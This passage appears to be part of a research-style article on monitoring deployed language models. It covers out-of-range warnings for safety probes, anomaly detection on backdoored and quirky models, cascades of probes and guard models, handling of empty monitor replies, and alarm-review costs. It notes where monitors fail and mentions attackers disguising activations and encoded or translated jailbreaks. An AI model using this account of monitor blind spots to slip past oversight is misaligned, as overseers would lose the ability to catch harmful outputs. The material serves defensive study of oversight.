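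The detectors also did not specifically find wrong answers. Bob's rule of thumb often gives the right answer, and for Mistral, the local outlier factor detected Bob's way of answering about equally well on questions where Alice and Bob would agree (average AUROC 0.841) and where they would differ (0.807). This could be useful to an overseer who wants to know that a model is relying on a bad rule before the rule fails, but many alarms would be about correct answers.

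Detection improved when the detector could also use unlabelled test data. The best such method looks for directions in which the new activations vary more than the trusted ones. Its average AUROC was 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. EleutherAI points out that Bob has only one unusual strategy, so the test data contain many examples of the same anomaly. The detector would not have this advantage against a new kind of attack that occurs only once.

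### Different detectors, mostly the same misses

Johnston and colleagues tried many other features and scores, but most of those based on activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the local outlier factor and Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97. Results from counting the SAE features that had never been active on trusted data correlated at 0.99 with those from Mahalanobis distance. The SAEs therefore added almost no independent information, although they came from the original models, not the fine-tuned ones.

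Attribution provided a more independent signal. It estimates how much the answer would change if each attention head's output were replaced by its average. On the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, the local outlier factor for Mistral scored 0.957 with attribution and 0.513 with activations. Attribution was no better on average, but it could catch some of the cases that distance misses.

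The score depends on how attribution features and activations are combined. On the same task, EleutherAI found that Mahalanobis distance scored 0.908 on attribution features alone. Joining them to the activations in one vector reduced this to 0.468, probably because the far more numerous activations outweighed them. Averaging separate scores for the two gave 0.909.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how strongly the trusted examples account for the model's behaviour on a new input, instead of using activations. The method achieved AUROCs of at least 0.98 for language models with backdoors (harmful behaviour that a hidden trigger sets off). It also worked in cases where an attacker had disguised the activations well enough to defeat other detectors.

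These AUROCs aren't comparable with the recalls in MOOD because, as Gao found, a probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a linear probe for falsified claims by AI agents that had an AUROC of 0.979 and caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. An average AUROC of 0.85 on quirky models could therefore mean very low recall at the 1% false alarm rate that Feng and colleagues used.

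### Linear probes and SAE monitors

Neither MOOD nor the quirky-model experiments tested whether a warning catches the failures that a linear probe or an SAE monitor misses. MOOD's monitors are fine-tuned language models, and Johnston and colleagues used probes and SAEs only as inputs to their detectors.

The comparison in MOOD that most resembles a linear probe used activations from the pretrained model, since fitting a probe also leaves the language model unchanged. In that comparison, Mahalanobis distance raised average recall by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. This suggests that the distance may not help probes much, but the evidence is weak because the monitor was still a fine-tuned guard and the activations came only from the last layer.

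The nearest direct study is by Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They fitted detectors to the activations of about 206,000 safe responses, and trained a linear probe with labelled unsafe examples for comparison. Their simpler SAE method sorts the safe examples into clusters, keeps only the features that are active most often, and measures how far a new response lies from the nearest cluster's centre. The other fits a small adjustment to the SAE for each cluster and uses the reconstruction error. The ranges below cover five models with at least 8 billion parameters:

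| Method | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972–0.993 | 90.5–96.4% |
| SAE features, distance from cluster centre | 0.856–0.937 | 26.4–67.5% |
| SAE reconstruction error by cluster | 0.896–0.919 | 45.0–71.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.843–0.914 | 40.9–64.1% |

The probe did best, but it had the advantage of labelled unsafe data. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the probe's misses the other methods caught, and recall alone doesn't show this, because a detector with 60% recall could catch most of those misses or none.

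When the harmless test traffic included two new kinds of text, the simpler SAE method's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across six models. On three of the six it was below 0.5, so the method usually ranked harmless text as more suspicious than harmful text. The probe still scored at least 0.953.

Chen and colleagues largely fixed this by rescaling the scores within each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. The AUROC rose to at least 0.962 on every model, and the false alarm rate on the new harmless text fell from 12–92% to at most 4.1%. But 1% can still mean hundreds of labels. On Llama 3 8B, a single cluster contained over 60,000 unsafe examples, so 1% of the unsafe data is more than 600 labels.

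The rescaling works because harmful and new harmless examples mostly fall in different clusters. On each model, one to three clusters contained half of the new harmless text, and none of these was among the clusters that contained half of the harmful text. Rescaling can therefore lower scores in the first group of clusters without lowering them in the second. But the labelled examples were of the same kinds as the test examples, so the experiment doesn't cover new kinds of harm. If such harm fell in the same clusters as the new harmless text, the rescaling would make it harder to detect.

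## What an oversight pipeline should do with a warning

When a validity score passes its threshold, the company no longer has a usable verdict from the probe, but a user is still waiting for a reply or an agent is about to run a command. The company has to choose in advance what the system will do. The main options are:

- **Log the case and continue.** This costs the user nothing, but any harm happens before a person looks at the log.
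- **Send the case to a stronger monitor.** This costs computation and some delay.
- **Ask a person.** This costs the most per case and is too slow for most live chats.
- **Switch to a less capable model.** A harmless user still gets an answer, and an attacker gets less help.
- **Block the request or pause the task.** This prevents the harm if the warning is right and stops legitimate work if it is wrong.

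Whichever it chooses, the company should treat the probe's verdict as missing. In the original test, 5 of the 936 chats the probe left unflagged were dangerous, or 0.5%, compared with 2% of all 1,000 chats. When the probe abstains, the estimated chance that a chat is dangerous should go back to 2%, assuming that unfamiliar chats are dangerous as often as others. A pipeline that records the abstention as "safe" wrongly lowers that estimate to 0.5%.

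*READY or Not* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate AI agents before companies deploy them. It distinguishes an indeterminate verdict, which can be a valid final answer, from the decision to send a case to a person. If a monitor returns "indeterminate" and this triggers no further step, the case goes through.

A drift alarm needs a different response because it doesn't identify any particular input. One action Leong suggests is to investigate the shift and label a sample of the traffic.

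### Empty answers from a monitor

Software can turn a missing answer into a verdict without anyone intending it. Leong asked OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the risk of 100 prompts, half of them harmful, from 0 to 1. These are reasoning models, which write hidden reasoning before they reply. With a limit of 16 tokens per reply, none of them returned a valid score for any prompt, because the hidden reasoning used up all 16 tokens. The visible reply was an empty string, with no error message. With a limit of 500 tokens, each model scored at least 99 of the prompts and separated harmful from harmless ones perfectly.

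Leong's program had been replacing empty replies with a score of 1.0, or "unsafe". In an earlier screening, this made several models appear to rate every prompt as dangerous, which he at first attributed to their training. People at least notice a monitor that flags everything. If the default had been "safe", the program would have passed every harmful prompt, and its records would have looked like those of a monitor that had checked everything and found nothing.

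Trying out the token limit on ordinary prompts might not reveal the problem. For o3, half of the simple harmless prompts got a valid score at a limit of 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with adversarial suffixes needed 117. By Leong's fitted curve, a limit of 70 tokens would be enough for about 98% of the harmless prompts. None of the ten harmful prompts he tried at that limit got a valid score. (They also differed from the harmless prompts in length and form, so their harmfulness may not be the reason.)

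Raising the token limit doesn't always help. With at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still returned no valid score for any of ten harmful prompts. Leong suggests that an empty reply could count as a flag, though he hasn't tested this. At a minimum, a pipeline should store "no answer" as its own value and track how often it occurs.

### How many alarms to expect

Suppose a company monitors a million conversations, 1,000 of which contain an unfamiliar kind of failure. Its warning catches 45% of these failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other conversations. In a second scenario, another 2% of the traffic is harmless but unfamiliar, and the warning flags 98% of it.

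| | Ordinary harmless traffic only | 2% of traffic harmless but unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 450 | 450 |
| False alarms on ordinary conversations | 9,990 | 9,790 |
| False alarms on unfamiliar conversations | 0 | 19,600 |
| Total alarms | 10,440 | 29,840 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| Failures missed | 550 | 550 |

These rates are illustrative. The 45% is close to the best average recall for Gemma 2 9B in the MOOD benchmark, and the 98% is close to the false alarm rate on harmless Swahili in the same benchmark. But nobody knows how common unfamiliar failures are in real traffic.

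If a person needs three minutes per alarm, the first scenario takes about 520 hours of review and the second about 1,490. A reviewer who judges 95% of cases correctly would confirm about 430 real failures in the second scenario, but would also mistake about 1,470 harmless conversations for failures. Blocking every flagged conversation would avoid the review, but it would stop 65 harmless conversations there for each real failure.

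*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that false alarms determine whether people can keep up with the queue. It recommends choosing the threshold on an expert-labelled test set that includes rare failures.

Reviewing everything is sometimes the right response. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) tested an environmental model at ten new sites, where its error rate was between 34% and 83%. A Mahalanobis threshold flagged every day at every station and sent every case to a reviewer. If the reviewer made no mistakes, this policy had the lowest cost at eight of the ten sites. But flagging everything doesn't help reviewers decide which cases to look at first, and the paper concludes that such a system needs calibration on local data before long-term use. Similarly, a company that sees nearly all of a new kind of traffic flagged should treat this as a problem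 with the deployment rather than as thousands of separate cases.

### Sending cases to a second monitor

Another program can check most alarms before they reach a person. In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute scores every input and passes some of them to one that uses more. Suppose a second monitor processes the 29,840 alarms and flags 90% of the real failures but only 2% of the harmless conversations. People then have about 990 cases to review, 41% of them real, and the second monitor processes only 3% of the traffic.

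McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* for using probes as the first filter. Their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 55% for the best language model they tried, so neither would do as the only monitor. But the probe used about a millionth of the compute. When a false alarm leads only to some extra computation, a company can accept far more of them, and the probe caught substantially more cases at false alarm rates of 20–40%.

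Their cascade sends a second monitor the inputs the probe is least sure about, which they define as those with scores closest to the median, and then averages the two monitors' scores. With the same amount of compute, this worked better than either monitor alone. It helped even when the second monitor was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes.

Kramár and colleagues combine probes with Gemini models in a similar way. A prompt passes if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and counts as an attack if the score is above an upper one. Prompts that score in between go to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model increased the error.

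### Why uncertainty is not enough

Both cascades use the probe's own score to decide which inputs to send to a second monitor. An input that the probe confidently gets wrong has an extreme score, so it never reaches that monitor. This is a serious limitation for unfamiliar inputs, since a linear probe can become more confident as an activation moves away from the probe's training data.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, instead predict how much a second opinion would help. For an input x with correct label y, they define the value of consulting the second monitor as

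v(x, y) = P_second(y | x) − P_probe(y | x)

where each term is the probability that a monitor gives to the correct label. A positive value means that replacing the probe's score would improve the verdict, and a negative value means it would make the verdict worse. The correct label isn't available at run time, so they train another probe to predict v from the activations and consult the second monitor when the prediction passes a threshold.

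Two of the paper's examples show the difference. In one, a user asked how to damage someone's car and the assistant explained how. The safety probe scored this exchange near 0 and the second monitor scored it near 1, so v was about 1.00. An uncertainty rule with a budget of 20% would send on about 26 inputs in a batch of 128, but it ranked this one 100th. In the other example, an ordinary report on a wrist scan, the safety probe correctly gave a score of 0.05 and the second monitor wrongly gave one near 1. The uncertainty rule ranked the report 24th and sent it on, which would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The new probe made the better choice in both cases.

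Pona and colleagues' method beat uncertainty-based routing by 4.0 points of AUROC and 2.8 points of accuracy when up to 35% of inputs could go to a second monitor, Gemma 3 27B. The margins were 4.4 and 6.6 points when the second monitor was a 1-billion-parameter model that was usually worse than the safety probe. The method also sent only about 35% of inputs to this weaker model, even when the limit was 80%.

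The comparison somewhat favours the new method. Pona and colleagues trained the probe that predicts v on 1,380 labelled examples from the same four datasets they used for testing, whereas the safety probe was trained only on synthetic data. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved a safety probe directly. Some of the 4.0 points may therefore come from the extra labels, and a company with 1,380 labelled examples might do as well by retraining its safety probe on them. The predictions of v were also rough, with a rank correlation of 0.33 between predicted and actual values for the strong monitor.

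Pona and colleagues can set the threshold to guarantee either a budget or a minimum accuracy. When they required at least 80% accuracy, thresholds chosen without a statistical test missed the target in 44% of 500 random splits of the data. Adding the test reduced this to 6%, but it found no acceptable threshold in a third of the splits, and it forwarded 45% of inputs instead of 21%. These guarantees assume that live traffic resembles the calibration data. The probe that predicts v also has its own validity range, so its predictions may be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, which is when the company needs them.

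### Errors that both monitors share

A second monitor adds little if it fails on the same inputs as the first. On Kramár and colleagues' long attack prompts, their ordinary attention probe missed 88% and the small language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 55%. At least 88 + 55 − 100 = 43% of the attacks must have got past both, so running both on every prompt would have caught at most 57%. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only 6%, so at most 6% could have got past both it and the probe.

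A company should therefore test its second monitor on the kinds of input that trigger the warning. If long tool records are the problem, good results on short chats are not a reason to trust the second monitor. Using several monitors of the same kind may not help much either, because their scores can be highly correlated, as Feng and colleagues found with five guard models. A human reviewer may have the same weakness as the probe, since one dangerous command is hard to spot among thousands of lines of output.

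The way a pipeline combines the two scores also matters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system for Claude models in which a probe selects which exchanges go to a second classifier, and the final decision uses the average of their logits. If the probe's logit is −3 and the classifier's is +2, the average is −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 38%, compared with 88% from the classifier alone. Averaging makes sense when the probe is within its validity range and its score is merely inconclusive. But if the pipeline used the classifier because the probe was out of range, the probe's score is in doubt, and the final decision should probably use the classifier's score alone.

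### Updating the tool after a warning

An oversight pipeline can also use flagged inputs to improve the tool. Yang and colleagues' AdaptiveGuard updates its guard model whenever a prompt's distance from familiar prompts passes a threshold. Each update changes only a small set of added parameters, which helps the model retain what it learned before.

Yang and colleagues tested this with ten kinds of jailbreak, feeding the guard one flagged prompt at a time and measuring its recall on 50 others of the same kind. The guard reached its best recall after a median of 2 updates (range 2 to 38), while Llama Guard needed a median of 4 with the same procedure. Prompts encoded in Base64 or translated into Zulu took longest to learn. When a single guard learned all ten kinds in sequence, it caught every test jailbreak. They describe testing each kind right after the guard had learned it, though, so this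 doesn't show that the guard still recognised the first kind after learning the tenth.

The experiment also left out the hardest part of the loop, deciding which flagged prompts are attacks, because every prompt used for an update was already known to be one. In the illustrative scenarios, more than 95% of flagged conversations are harmless. A guard that learned to treat them all as attacks would soon block Swahili or any other unfamiliar but legitimate traffic. Yang and colleagues' tests would not have revealed this problem, because they contained no harmless encoded or translated prompts.

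The guard kept an F1 score (an average of recall and the share of flags that are correct) of about 85% on its original kind of prompt. But 640 of the 954 prompts in that test were unsafe. If the F1 score refers to the unsafe prompts, as it usually does, a guard that flagged everything would have scored about 80%.

A person therefore needs to label flagged inputs before the tool learns from them, and collecting useful labels may take a while. The 32 examples that helped McKenzie and colleagues' probe included 16 high-stakes ones. To find 16 real failures, reviewers would have to check about 370 alarms in the first scenario and about 1,060 in the second.

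Adding flagged inputs to the reference sample without review carries the opposite risk, that the warning will stop flagging harmful cases. Suppose the reference sample contains 40,000 conversations, and the company adds all 10,440 flagged ones from the first scenario. If the 450 failures among them are all of one kind and lie 100 standard deviations from the mean along one direction, a simplified calculation suggests that their squared distance along that direction would fall from 10,000 to about 110. With 4,096 dimensions, the total squared distance for ordinary conversations already varies by about 90, so the warning would probably miss the next failure of that kind.

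Careful labelling reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because harmless Swahili conversations can make harmful ones look familiar too. Before a company accepts a new kind of input as normal, it should check that the monitor catches harmful examples of that kind. It should also keep the old reference sample. Leong keeps his fixed while the drift test runs, which prevents slow changes from entering the sample they are compared with.

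Warnings of every kind also tend to weaken when someone deliberately optimises against them.

### What the laboratories describe

Companies already use probes in cascades. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a probe that screens all of Fable's traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a language-model classifier. The probe's and classifier's results together determine whether the exchange is blocked. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agentic tasks, which should extend the classifiers' range. Its explanation of these safeguards doesn't mention any check on whether an input lies outside the probe's range.

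OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), also from September, says that the company added classifiers on activations to detect cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. For Astra, it added separate classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. If these pause a task, ChatGPT or Codex users may be asked to review the action, while an API task stops. OpenAI doesn't mention an out-of-range check either. It does warn that its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks. Long tasks may be less familiar to the classifiers, but they also give any monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, and OpenAI doesn't say which explanation applies.

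In the Google DeepMind cascade that Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe's score alone determines which prompts go to the language model. Any of the three companies may run unpublished checks.
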